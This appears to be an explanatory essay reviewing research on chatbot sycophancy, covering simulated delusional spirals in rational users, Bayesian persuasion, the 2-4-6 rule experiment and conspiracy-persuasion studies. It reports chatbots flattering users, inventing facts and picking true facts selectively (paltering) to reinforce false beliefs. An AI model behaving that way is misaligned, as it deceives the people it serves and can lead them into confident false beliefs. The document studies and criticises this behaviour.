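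*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) suggests that the answer depends on the model. It finds that Gemma 3 12B represents sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions in a more unified way than Llama 3.1 8B does.

Much sycophancy occurs where there is no fact to correct. According to Anthropic figures quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in conversations about spirituality.

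### When the user knows more, and when the model really is ignorant

Some agreement is reasonable, because a user usually knows more than a chatbot about her own job, family or town, and she is sometimes right about a general fact that the model has wrong. Shapira and colleagues included such cases. Llama 3.1 8B moved towards the user's suggestion almost as much when it introduced an error (5.59 units of log-odds) as when it corrected one (5.91). Zeroing the 1,000 weights cut these shifts to 3.63 and 2.95 respectively, so the model lost more of the useful deference than of the harmful kind.

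Other errors do come from ignorance. A chatbot that invents a library's opening date needs the right date, which a search of the town's records would supply. Ignorance also contributes to some of the failures with delusional users. When Aquilina and colleagues asked OLMo 3 7B whether a user held delusional beliefs, it missed 80% of the delusional messages, so it could hardly be expected to challenge them.

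Better knowledge may also make a model harder to sway. Yao and colleagues found that models abandoned loosely held answers more readily than firmly held ones, so training that makes a model more confident in a fact could help it withstand pushback. Looking things up could help even when the model already has the answer, because a credible source in the conversation can outweigh the user's opinion. But a wrong answer that a user merely attributes to a lookup tool sways most models nearly as much as one the tool itself returns.

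Telling a model to be accurate can help even when it has also been told to mislead people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), nearly 4,000 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued for or against it. Models told to promote the theory substantially increased belief in it. Adding an instruction to give only accurate information made them much less effective, although the instruction gave them no new information about the theory.

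## Can a perfectly rational user be drawn into a delusional spiral?

A user who follows the rules of probability perfectly can still become certain of something false if she takes a sycophantic chatbot to be impartial. Chandra and colleagues showed this in February 2026 by simulating conversations between a chatbot and a user who neither wants flattery nor tends to seek agreement. She only does Bayesian updating, which means revising a belief in proportion to how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. They also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be flattering her. She goes wrong far less often, and it is unclear how much of her remaining error the chatbot causes.

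### One round of the conversation

The whole conversation concerns one yes-or-no question. Suppose the question is whether this year's flu shot is safe, and that it is. The user starts out thinking that safe and unsafe are equally likely. Each round then has four steps:

1. The user voices a view, drawn at random from her belief. If she is 70% sure that the shot is unsafe, she says "unsafe" with a probability of 70% and "safe" with a probability of 30%.
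2. The bot sees k facts that are hidden from the user. In the simulations, k is 2. Because the shot is safe, each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to safety and a 2/5 chance of pointing to danger. If the shot were unsafe, these chances would be the other way round.
3. The bot picks a reply. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it picks whatever will most strengthen the view she has just voiced, and it invents a fact if neither real one will do. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
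4. The user updates her belief.

The user knows the 3/5 and 2/5 probabilities. To her, a report of danger is 1.5 times as likely if the shot is unsafe as if it is safe, so each one multiplies her odds on "unsafe" by 1.5. Each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Opposite reports cancel out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If reports of danger lead by eleven, her odds are 1.5¹¹, or about 86 to 1, which means she is 98.9% confident that the shot is unsafe. With a lead of twelve, her odds are about 130 to 1 and her confidence is 99.2%.

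Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds, so a lead of twelve is enough. They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π.

### Why the naive user gets trapped

The naive user assumes that every report is a real fact, picked at random. When π is 0, this assumption is correct and she nearly always reaches the truth, though bad luck can still mislead her. In an endless conversation, the chance that reports of danger ever outnumber the others by twelve is (2/3)¹², or about 1 in 130. Within 100 rounds, it is about 0.7%.

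Sycophancy makes bad luck feed on itself. If b is her current belief in the falsehood, the chance that the next report supports the falsehood is

$$(1-\pi)\cdot\tfrac{2}{5} + \pi\, b$$

The first term comes from honest reports. The second comes from sycophantic replies, which confirm the falsehood when she voices it, as she does with probability b.

| Lead of reports for the falsehood | Her belief in it | Next report supports it, π = 0 | π = 0.1 | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
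|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 41% | 45% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 42% | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 44% | 59% | 77% |
| 6 | 92% | 40% | 45% | 66% | 92% |

With an impartial bot, the odds of another misleading report stay the same however deluded she is, so the reports still tend to move her back toward the truth. At π = 0.5, that tendency disappears once she is 60% sure of the falsehood, which takes a single misleading report. Beyond that point, the conversation tends to make her more sure of it. In general, the tipping point is b = 0.4 + 0.1/π. For π below 1/6 this exceeds 100%, so there is no tipping point and the reports favour the truth at every stage. But they favour it less strongly than an impartial bot's would, so an unlucky run is more likely to take her to the threshold.

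In the simulations, catastrophic spirals were already more common at π = 0.1 than at π = 0, and their rate rose to about one half at π = 1. The rules above imply a rate of roughly 30% at π = 0.5. One half is the natural ceiling because the facts have no effect when the bot always flatters, so the user is as likely to become certain that the shot is safe as that it is unsafe. Konigsberg (2026) rebuilt the simulation in *The Sycophancy Externality* and also found that about 45% of naive users became deluded at a high sycophancy rate.

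A bot that invents facts would mislead people even if it did not flatter them, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated one that errs at random. It misled the naive user less often than the sycophantic bot did, because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas sycophantic ones all push her in the direction she is already leaning. If all the random bot's reports are invented and each is equally likely to point either way, she has about a 23% chance of reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds, less than half the rate for pure flattery.

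Batista and Griffiths reached a similar conclusion with a different model. Their user forms a hypothesis from some initial evidence and tells the chatbot, which produces examples that fit the hypothesis instead of examples drawn from the world. She treats the chatbot's examples as independent evidence. Averaged over many such users, belief in each hypothesis stays where it began, so the population learns nothing, but each user grows more certain of the hypothesis she voiced. If the initial evidence makes a falsehood 30% likely, about 30% of users end up convinced of it.

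Both models depend on a user who misunderstands where her evidence comes from. The naive user calculates perfectly, but she assigns zero probability to the bot flattering her, so nothing it does can make her suspicious. The probability that an impartial bot would agree with her 20 times in a row is at most 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. After that much agreement, a user who had allowed even a small chance of flattery would take it seriously.

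### A user who suspects flattery

The informed user allows for sycophancy. She knows how a sycophantic bot picks its replies, including that it may invent facts, but she doesn't know how often the bot is sycophantic (π). At the start, she considers every value of π from 0 to 1 equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about the flu shot and the bot together.

Her advantage is easiest to see in a user who knows π exactly. She learns less from agreement than from contradiction, because a flatterer always agrees and never contradicts. If the bot contradicts the view she has voiced, the reply must be honest, and she divides her odds on that view by the full 1.5. If it agrees, she multiplies them by only

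$$\frac{\pi + \tfrac{3}{5}(1-\pi)}{\pi + \tfrac{2}{5}(1-\pi)}$$

which is the chance of agreement if her view is true, divided by the chance of agreement if it is false.

| Sycophancy rate π | Agreement multiplies her odds by | Agreeing replies needed to go from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 219 |
| 1 | 1.00 | no number is enough |

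At π = 0.9, 100 rounds of unbroken agreement would not convince her. The informed user has to estimate π as she goes, which takes time, and she can get it wrong. On average she succeeds, and her final estimate is higher when the true value is higher. She concludes that a heavily sycophantic bot is unreliable and stays close to 50% on the question itself. She finds a mildly sycophantic bot's replies informative and usually moves towards the truth.

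Chandra and colleagues found far fewer catastrophic spirals for the informed user than for the naive user at every value of π, but between π = 0.1 and π = 0.5 she still became deluded significantly more often than she did with an impartial bot. From 0.6 upwards the rate declined, because constant flattery is easy to recognise. The risk is therefore greatest when the bot contradicts her enough to earn some trust but still flatters her often enough to mislead her.

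The bot that errs at random generally misled the informed user less often than the sycophantic bot did, but it misled her more often when π was 0.8 or higher. She can learn to spot sycophantic inventions because they follow what she has just said, whereas random ones are unrelated to it and she rarely sees an honest report to compare them with.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Economists had already shown that a person can be persuaded by someone whose methods she fully understands. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants to convict as many defendants as possible, and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation and must by law report the result honestly.

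If the prosecutor investigates thoroughly, the judge convicts only the 30% of defendants who are guilty. He gets more convictions with a cruder test that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the test incriminates 30 of each. When the judge sees an incriminating result, guilt and innocence are equally likely, and she convicts. She therefore convicts 60 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the test to get convictions.

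The judge makes no mistake. Her belief in guilt rises from 30% to 50% for 60 defendants and falls to zero for the other 40, so it still averages 30%. The only limit that rational updating places on a persuader is that he cannot change this average, so he can still choose how her beliefs are spread around it.

Konigsberg describes the model of Chandra and colleagues as an application of this theory to chatbots, and the informed user does resemble the judge. But the prosecutor always wants a conviction, whereas the bot supports whatever the user has just said. The prosecutor also has to commit to a test before he sees the result, and the judge knows which test he chose. The naive user is more like a judge who believes a neutral party designed the test.

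The standard of proof also makes a large difference. The prosecutor gains so much because the judge needs to be only 50% sure to convict. Suppose the judge had to be 99% sure, and half of all defendants were guilty. For every 99 guilty defendants a test incriminated, it could then incriminate at most one innocent defendant, so no prosecutor could convict more than 1 in 99 of the innocent. In the simulations, a delusional spiral likewise means that a user's confidence rises from 50% to 99%.

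### How often can a well-informed user go wrong?

The same limit of 1 in 99 applies to a conversation with many rounds if the user starts at 50%, the bot picks its replies the way she thinks it does, and the sycophancy rates of the bots she might meet are spread as she expects, which here means evenly from 0 to 1. Chandra and colleagues do not state this bound, but it follows from their assumptions about the informed user and a classical theorem.

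Let $O_t$ be her odds on the falsehood after round $t$, that is, her probability for the falsehood divided by her probability for the truth. By Bayes's rule, a reply $\rho$ multiplies these odds by $P(\rho \mid \text{false})/P(\rho \mid \text{true})$. The numerator is the probability she would give the reply if the falsehood were so, and the denominator is the probability she gives it on the truth, both averaged over her current beliefs about π. Since her picture of the bot is right, replies actually occur with the probabilities in the denominator. Her average odds after the next reply are therefore

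$$\sum_{\rho} P(\rho \mid \text{true}) \cdot O_t \cdot \frac{P(\rho \mid \text{false})}{P(\rho \mid \text{true})} \;=\; O_t \sum_{\rho} P(\rho \mid \text{false}) \;=\; O_t$$

The denominators cancel and the remaining probabilities add up to one, so her odds on the falsehood stay the same on average, whatever has happened so far. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

Her odds begin at 1, and 99% certainty corresponds to odds of 99. Imagine stopping every conversation at the moment the odds reach 99, if they ever do, and letting the others run on. The average odds cannot exceed the starting value of 1. If a share $x$ of conversations stop, they alone contribute at least $99x$ to that average, so

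$$99x \le 1, \qquad x \le \tfrac{1}{99} \approx 1.01\%$$

This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in his 1939 thesis. Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, explain it through gambling. Someone who starts with a dollar, bets at fair odds and never risks more than she has is unlikely ever to become rich. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts the chance of ever doubling one's money this way at no more than one half. By the same rule, the chance of ever multiplying it by 99 is at most 1 in 99, and this limit holds however long the conversation lasts.

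The cap can be checked against the impartial bot, where the exact chance was 1 in 130, slightly below the cap. It is lower because her odds jump from 86 straight to 130, skipping 99. According to *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (2024), Ville's inequality is exact only if the quantity never jumps past the threshold in this way.

The naive user has no such protection, because she updates her odds as if the bot were impartial when it is actually sycophantic. Suppose the bot always flatters and she is 60% sure of the falsehood. The next reply has a 60% chance of multiplying her odds by 1.5 and a 40% chance of dividing them by 1.5. On average, her odds grow by about 17% in a single round. With an impartial bot, the average growth would be zero.

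The bound is consistent with what Chandra and colleagues report for the informed user. It limits her average rate across all values of π, so the rate can be higher between 0.1 and 0.5 if it is lower elsewhere, and they found a decline at higher values. With their 10,000 runs, a rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, so even an increase of a few tenths of a point can be statistically significant. By comparison, the naive user's rate at π = 0.5 is about 30%.

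An error rate of this size is consistent with good judgement, because a person whose beliefs match the evidence will still be wrong in about one in a hundred of the cases where she is 99% sure. The cap is the same for impartial and sycophantic bots, so under these conditions sycophancy cannot raise the informed user's average error rate above what she would have to accept from any noisy source. The main harm from a heavily sycophantic bot is that she learns little from it. She finishes the conversation near 50% confidence, when an impartial bot would have led her to the truth.

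This protection is weaker than it may seem, because most people use one or two chatbots, not the full range. Similarly, one of the error limits for product experiments in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (Schultzberg and Frånberg, 2026) holds only on average over the effect sizes the experimenter expects. The informed user's protection against a particular kind of bot depends on how likely she thought that kind was. If she gave it a prior probability of 10%, the cap on her delusion rate with that kind is ten times the overall cap, or about 10%. If she gave it 1%, the cap exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, although she might still learn quickly enough to escape.

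Many real people therefore fall between the naive and informed users. They know that chatbots flatter but underestimate how much, or assume it happens only to other people. Others may discount flattery more heavily than the informed user does.

### What the model leaves out

Konigsberg sees the perfectly rational user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist delusion, so if she can be deluded, they certainly can. The argument is convincing against the idea that victims must have been lazy or irrational, which Chandra and colleagues also reject, but less convincing as a prediction. A real person reasons less well than the naive user, but she may know more about what chatbots are like, and she has other ways of finding out that she is wrong.

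In the model, the user gets every fact from the bot. She cannot look anything up, ask her doctor, or have the flu shot and see what happens. Even occasional outside evidence would matter, because it would keep favouring the truth however deluded she became, whereas the bot's replies do not. But people in long spirals often withdraw from friends and family, as Chandra and colleagues point out, so the model may describe the later stages of a spiral better than the beginning.

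The user also has no stake in the answer. She doesn't mind whether the shot turns out to be safe or unsafe, whereas a man who believes he has made a great discovery wants it to be true. He might give agreement more weight than it deserves, or stop asking when the bot begins to disagree. Such motives were deliberately left out to show that a spiral can happen without them. The simulated rates are therefore weak evidence about people who do have them.

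The loop also depends on her voicing a view in every round, because the bot can flatter only an opinion it knows about. If she asked neutral questions, the bot would have nothing to confirm and the loop would not start. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, she sometimes voices the view she thinks less likely. If she always voiced the view she thought likelier, the loop would be stronger. At π = 0.5, if she were just over 50% confident in the falsehood, the next report would then have a 70% chance of supporting it.

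Chandra and colleagues answer the point about low rates with Altman's remark about scale. They accept that awareness and factual replies can, in some cases, reduce the danger to slightly more than an impartial bot would pose, but even that small increase could harm many people. The reasoning is sound, although we can't tell from the simulated percentages how large the real increase would be. The percentages apply to people who spend 100 rounds on one question, start out undecided and hear from nobody else, and they would change with a different threshold or strength of evidence. The model shows that sycophancy can cause spirals in rational users, and how, but estimating how often this happens to actual users takes other evidence.

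### Tipping points and other people

Several researchers extended the model in 2026. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) replaces the separate rounds with a belief that changes continuously. The belief is measured in log-odds, where zero means undecided and values further from zero mean greater certainty. The user's own scepticism pulls the belief back towards zero at a rate set by r, while the conversation pushes it away from zero with a strength a, which is the product of how much the chatbot echoes her and how much she enjoys being flattered.

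If she initially finds both answers equally appealing, the outcome depends on whether a exceeds 2r. Below that value, she returns to being undecided. Above it, a slight lean in either direction grows until she settles into one of two opposing convictions. These need not be extreme. According to the paper's equation, a feedback strength of twice the tipping value leaves her about 90% sure, and a stable belief of 99% would require almost eleven times the tipping value.

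In the equation, reliable evidence from outside the loop also pushes her belief steadily towards the truth. If it is strong enough, the false conviction stops being stable and her belief moves to the true side. This agrees with what the simpler model suggests about outside sources. However, Ghosh and colleagues chose the two forces for their general shape and did not measure them in real users. They also assume that flattery has almost no effect on an informed user, so their model cannot test whether awareness is enough to protect her.

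*Teacher Knows It Best* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) describes a related model by Gallacher in which the chatbot also changes, adjusting its sycophancy rate to how satisfied the user is. In the model, sycophancy and satisfaction then reinforce each other, spirals develop faster, and a chatbot can become sycophantic even if it didn't start that way.

Two of the extensions add other people, as victims in one and rescuers in the other. Konigsberg has the user finish with the chatbot and then talk to a friend, who assumes the user is an ordinary honest informant. After ten rounds with a naive user of a fully sycophantic chatbot, the friend's belief differed by about 10% from what it would have been with an impartial chatbot. Informed users were hardly ever deluded, but they passed on 85–95% as much distortion as naive users did.

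Konigsberg concludes that a person's vigilance protects her but not the people she talks to. This finding is less alarming than it sounds because his measure counts any difference from the impartial case, including a friend who merely learns less. An informed user who has rightly decided to ignore a flattering chatbot has little knowledge to pass on, so her friend will count as affected even if neither of them believes anything false. Konigsberg also suggests that moderate-sounding errors spread because listeners do not challenge them, but the friend in his model cannot challenge anyone.

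In *Teacher Knows It Best*, a chatbot and neighbours in a social network both influence each user. The simulated network stayed deluded unless a small number of well-connected people, the "teachers", moved steadily towards the truth and ignored the pressure to conform. Ghosh and colleagues derive a formula for how long the recovery takes. If the budget is fixed and the teachers start out sufficiently deluded themselves, a few who learn quickly work better than many who learn slowly. The model assumes that the teachers move towards the truth, so it doesn't explain how people in a real community would come to know better than the chatbot, or why anyone would listen to them.

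## Would it be enough for the chatbot to say only true things?

A chatbot that says only true things can still lead people to false beliefs, because it chooses which true things to mention. Truthfulness reduces this danger in simulations and in experiments with people. How much it helps depends on how many facts the chatbot can choose from and on whether anything makes it choose fairly.

### What a flatterer can do with two facts

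Chandra and colleagues' factual sycophant works like the bot that invents facts, except that it can report only one of the two real facts it sees in each round. As before, each fact about the flu shot has a 60% chance of suggesting that the shot is safe, which is true, and a 40% chance of suggesting that it is dangerous. If neither fact supports what the user has just said, the bot has to contradict her. The bot represents a chatbot that retrieves documents and cites its sources, but whose post-training still rewards it for winning approval.

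Suppose the bot flatters in every round (π = 1). When the user says the shot is unsafe, the bot can confirm her false view with a true fact unless both facts point to safety, which happens in 0.6² = 36% of rounds. It can therefore confirm her view in 64% of rounds, while an impartial bot, which picks one of the two facts at random, would confirm it in 40%. When she says the shot is safe, the flattering bot can support her with a true fact in 1 − 0.4² = 84% of rounds, compared with 60% for the impartial bot.

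If b is her belief in the falsehood, she voices it with probability b, so the chance that the next report supports it is

$$0.64\,b + 0.16\,(1-b) = 0.16 + 0.48\,b$$

The 0.16 is for rounds in which she voices the truth but both facts happen to point to danger.

| Her belief in the falsehood | Next report supports it: impartial bot | Factual sycophant, π = 1 | Inventing sycophant, π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
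| 50% | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 60% |
| 69% | 40% | 49% | 69% |
| 77% | 40% | 53% | 77% |
| 92% | 40% | 60% | 92% |

While she is undecided, the factual sycophant misleads her no more often than an impartial bot would. The share of misleading reports passes one half when b = 0.34/0.48, or about 71%. The naive user gives every report the same weight, so beyond that point the conversation tends to make her surer of the falsehood. She gets there once reports of danger lead by three. With the inventing bot, a lead of one is enough. (The 71% applies to log-odds, which every report moves by the same amount. In percentage points the turning point is about 86%, because a confident person loses more points to a contrary report than she gains from a supporting one.)

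In the simulations, the naive user fell into catastrophic spirals less often with the factual sycophant than with the inventing one, but more often than with an impartial bot. The difference from the impartial bot was significant even at π = 0.1. At π = 1, the rules above imply that about 15% of conversations with the factual sycophant end in a spiral, compared with half for the inventing bot and under 1% for the impartial one.

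The improvement from one half to 15% depends heavily on the bot having only two facts to choose from, a number that Chandra and colleagues picked for convenience. A chatbot with web access has far more. Applying the same rules to larger selections shows how quickly the benefit of truthfulness shrinks:

| Facts to choose from each round | A true fact can support the falsehood | Conversations that end in a spiral, with no limit on length |
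|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as an impartial bot) | 40% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 64% | 15% |
| 5 | 92% | 40% |
| 10 | 99% | 49% |

With ten facts to choose from, a flatterer hardly ever needs to invent anything.

Truthfulness protects the user better when the evidence is lopsided. If 95% of the facts pointed to safety, a bot with two facts to choose from would have a worrying one in only about 10% of rounds, and a bot with ten would have one in about 40%. Most of the facts it reported would therefore still point to safety, however deluded she became. The bot would need at least 14 facts per round to confirm a firm false belief more than half the time. Finding that many would be hard if the question were whether a square has five sides, but not if it were whether a vaccine has ever harmed anyone.

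### Why truthful flattery is harder to see through

The informed user does much better than the naive user with either sycophantic bot, but the factual bot deludes her more often than the inventing one. With the factual bot, her rate of catastrophic spirals rises with π and is significantly higher than with the impartial bot from π = 0.2 upwards. With the inventing bot, the rate falls again at high values of π.

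Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions, and the arithmetic supports this. A bot that always flatters the user, inventing facts when necessary, never contradicts her, which soon looks suspicious. A factual sycophant contradicts her in 16% of rounds when she states the truth and in 36% when she states the falsehood, so it looks much more like an independent source.

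A second, less worrying reason is that the factual sycophant is still worth listening to. Whatever the value of π, it agrees with her true statements 20 percentage points more often than with her false ones, because facts that support the truth are easier to find. With the inventing bot, this gap shrinks from 20 points at π = 0 to nothing at π = 1. If she knows that a factual bot flatters in every round, its agreement should still multiply her odds on the view she voiced by 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, and its disagreement should divide them by 0.36/0.16, or 2.25. She is therefore right to keep updating, although, like anyone who learns from noisy evidence, she will occasionally get a run of misleading responses.

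Her risk also stays small, because her average rate of delusion has the same limit of 1 in 99, under the same conditions, whether the bot is factual or makes things up. The danger is greater for people who see citations, check that they are genuine, and conclude that the chatbot is impartial.

### Evidence that comes from the user's own guess

Batista and Griffiths reached their result about selective evidence with a more general argument, which does not depend on a yes-or-no question or on particular probabilities. Their user sees some initial evidence, $d_0$, and assigns a probability $p(h \mid d_0)$ to each hypothesis $h$. She picks one hypothesis, $h^*$, according to these probabilities and tells the chatbot which one she picked.

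An impartial chatbot would ignore her guess and give her examples from the world. Each example $d$ adds $\log p(d \mid h)$ to the score of each hypothesis $h$, and over many examples the hypothesis that best predicts the world gets the highest score. If the truth is among the hypotheses she is considering, she will eventually become certain of it.

The sycophantic chatbot gives her an example, $d_1$, of the kind that her own guess would produce. She does not know this, so she updates as if the example came from the world:

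$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) = \frac{p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)}{\sum_{h'} p(d_1 \mid h')\, p(h' \mid d_0)}$$

To find her average belief after the reply, we multiply this by the probability that the chatbot gives her $d_1$, and add up over all the possible examples. That probability is $\sum_{h^*} p(d_1 \mid h^*)\, p(h^* \mid d_0)$, because the chatbot's example depends on her guess and her guess depends on her beliefs. It is the same sum as the denominator, so the two cancel:

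$$\sum_{d_1} p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0) = p(h \mid d_0)$$

On average, the user's belief in each hypothesis ends where it began. She learns nothing from the examples except what she guessed, which she already knew. But to an individual user, the examples seem informative. If the chatbot keeps drawing them from the same guess, that guess predicts them best, so the process that would have led her to the truth makes her certain of the guess instead.

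Suppose a user sees the numbers 2-4-6 and guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two", when the actual rule is "any three even numbers". The chatbot offers 8-10-12 as another example. The even numbers up to 100 form 125,000 ordered triples (allowing repeats), and only 48 of them go up by two. If she thinks the chatbot picked its example at random from those that fit the rule, 8-10-12 is about 2,600 times as likely under her guess as under the actual rule, so she has good reason to treat it as strong evidence for her guess. Yet 8-10-12 also fits the actual rule, as does every other example of her rule that the chatbot could give.

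The examples stay true only because every sequence that fits her guess also fits the real rule. Had she guessed "numbers that go up by two, odd or even", a chatbot following her guess would sometimes have offered 3-5-7, which breaks the real rule. Fact-checking would stop it from doing that.

### The 2-4-6 experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the theory with a version of this game, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They recruited 557 people online to find a rule with help from GPT-5.1. Everyone began with 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The chatbot then showed them another sequence, and they guessed again. There were three rounds, so each person saw only two sequences after the first. The rule was that all three numbers must be even.

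The researchers used different system prompts to create five versions of the chatbot:

| Version | What the researchers told it to show | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even-number sequences from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Sequences that fit the true rule but not the guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sequences, but enthusiastic validation | 11.8% |
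| Confirming | Sequences that fit both the guess and the true rule | 8.4% |
| Unmodified | No instruction about how to choose sequences | 5.9% |

People who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the unmodified chatbot, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The random, disconfirming and confirming versions best test whether saying only true things is enough, because the researchers instructed all three to give examples that fit the rule. The other two versions had no such instruction, although Batista and Griffiths report that the model chose valid examples.

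Confidence showed the opposite pattern. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 9.5 points on average with the confirming chatbot and by 5.4 with the unmodified one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and by 56.8 with the random one. Most people in every group failed to find the rule, so losing confidence was usually appropriate. Among those who failed, the confirming chatbot raised confidence by 10.5 points and the disconfirming one lowered it by 15.8.

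One of Batista and Griffiths's main predictions was that people would find the rule less often with confirming examples than with disconfirming ones. The rates were 8.4% and 14.1%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). People using the unmodified chatbot also found the rule less often than people using the disconfirming one, but this difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The evidence of harm to discovery therefore comes mainly from comparisons with the random group, while the effect on confidence is clear in all the comparisons.

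More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the people who dropped out were the ones who were stuck, the random group's results look better than they should. But this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if a fifth of that group had left and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate would still have been about 24%.

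Batista and Griffiths also conclude that the unmodified chatbot behaves much like one told to confirm the user's guesses. The two groups' results were statistically equivalent, but the test for discovery allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points in either direction, which is a loose standard when the discovery rates are 5.9% and 8.4%. The experiment also does not show why the unmodified model chose as it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have learned from human ratings to agree, taken a stated guess as a request to check it, or continued the pattern in the conversation.

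The disconfirming chatbot did poorly. For the guess "increases by two", it might offer 2-8-14, which refutes the guess but suggests another rule that is too narrow, "increases by the same amount". Contradicting a user is therefore no substitute for showing her a fair sample. The game is abstract, took about five minutes, and suits the theory unusually well, because people who see 2-4-6 tend to guess rules that are narrower than the real one. People with false beliefs about medicine or politics may have more reason to resist the examples a chatbot picks for them, or more reason to welcome them.

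### True claims about real beliefs

Costello and colleagues tested beliefs closer to everyday ones in their experiments on conspiracy theories, about 91% of which were false by their fact-check. When they told GPT-4o to argue for a theory that a participant was unsure about, belief rose by 11.9 points out of 100. In a separate experiment, they also told it to use only accurate arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points. The share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

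Part of that protection came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it set out the facts. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its original effect. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

Some claims were still false, so this did not test truthful persuasion alone. But belief also rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. The model had also been instructed to persuade, whereas a sycophant sides with the user. The result shows that mostly true claims can move real people towards a falsehood, but it doesn't measure how often a flattering chatbot does this.

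*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of political attitudes in which some sycophantic chatbots supplied facts and others only validated the user. The experiment had 1,183 participants and used three models, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are "better than average"*. One-sided facts accounted for most of the increase in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. Removing the compliments but not the one-sided selection of facts would therefore miss much of the effect on belief. The experiment varied how one-sided the facts were, but not whether they were true.

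Chatbots can also tailor an answer without changing the facts in it. *AI Pandering*, an audit of ChatGPT and Grok, used language models to play users who had different politics but never stated their ideology outright. It reports that the chatbots recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different degrees of confidence in identical facts. A fact-checker who checked each claim separately could pass all of these answers.

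The best evidence on the other side is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). Their chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the way the user was leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together if they talked to the chatbot than if they had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some slant and allow for it, as the informed user does, so they still learn from the arguments. When the researchers made the chatbot more slanted, users converged less but did not diverge.

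This is consistent with the calculation for the factual sycophant, whose reports are informative. It also limits what the simulations can establish. They show that selective truths can mislead a user who trusts them too much, but ordinary users may be more cautious, at least when they make a single decision after a short chat.

### Fair selection without retraining

Even if accuracy is not enough, developers do not necessarily have to retrain the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues advise addressing sycophancy directly but do not specify a method. In their model, the harm comes from the bot choosing which facts to present based on what the user says. Anything that stops this makes the bot impartial, whether it is a change to training, an instruction, or a separate program that picks the facts.

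In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, for example, the random version used the same GPT-5.1 as the others and differed only in its instructions and its list of sequences. So the model's training did not prevent it from presenting evidence fairly. But the researchers knew the rule and wrote the list in advance, which nobody can do for every question that users ask.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that people tend to search in a way that reflects what they already believe, even when they are not trying to confirm it. Someone who thinks caffeine is harmful is more likely to look up its risks than its benefits. The answer then shares the question's slant. When participants read ChatGPT's answer to either "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", the two groups' beliefs afterwards differed by about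 half a standard deviation, although the answers acknowledged the opposing view.

In another of their experiments, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. One version was prompted to give the most relevant and accurate answer, and the other to give a balanced view with several perspectives. People who used the balanced version came away with more positive beliefs about ageing and found it just as useful and relevant. The experiment shows that a prompt can change what people conclude, but since nobody scored these beliefs against a correct answer, it doesn't show that the prompt brought people closer to the truth.

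A Google experiment with 751 people better measures whether broader evidence weakens the influence of earlier beliefs. When participants used their own search terms, a one-point difference in their beliefs about caffeine beforehand predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards. When everyone searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks", the predicted difference fell modestly, to 0.55 points.

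The correction can also happen before the model receives any evidence. Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing sometimes rewrote a slanted query, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it did so inconsistently, and its answers about caffeine still shifted people's beliefs depending on how the researchers had worded the query. Retraining a model to flatter less might not solve this problem either, since a chatbot may answer a one-sided question as asked for reasons other than sycophancy.

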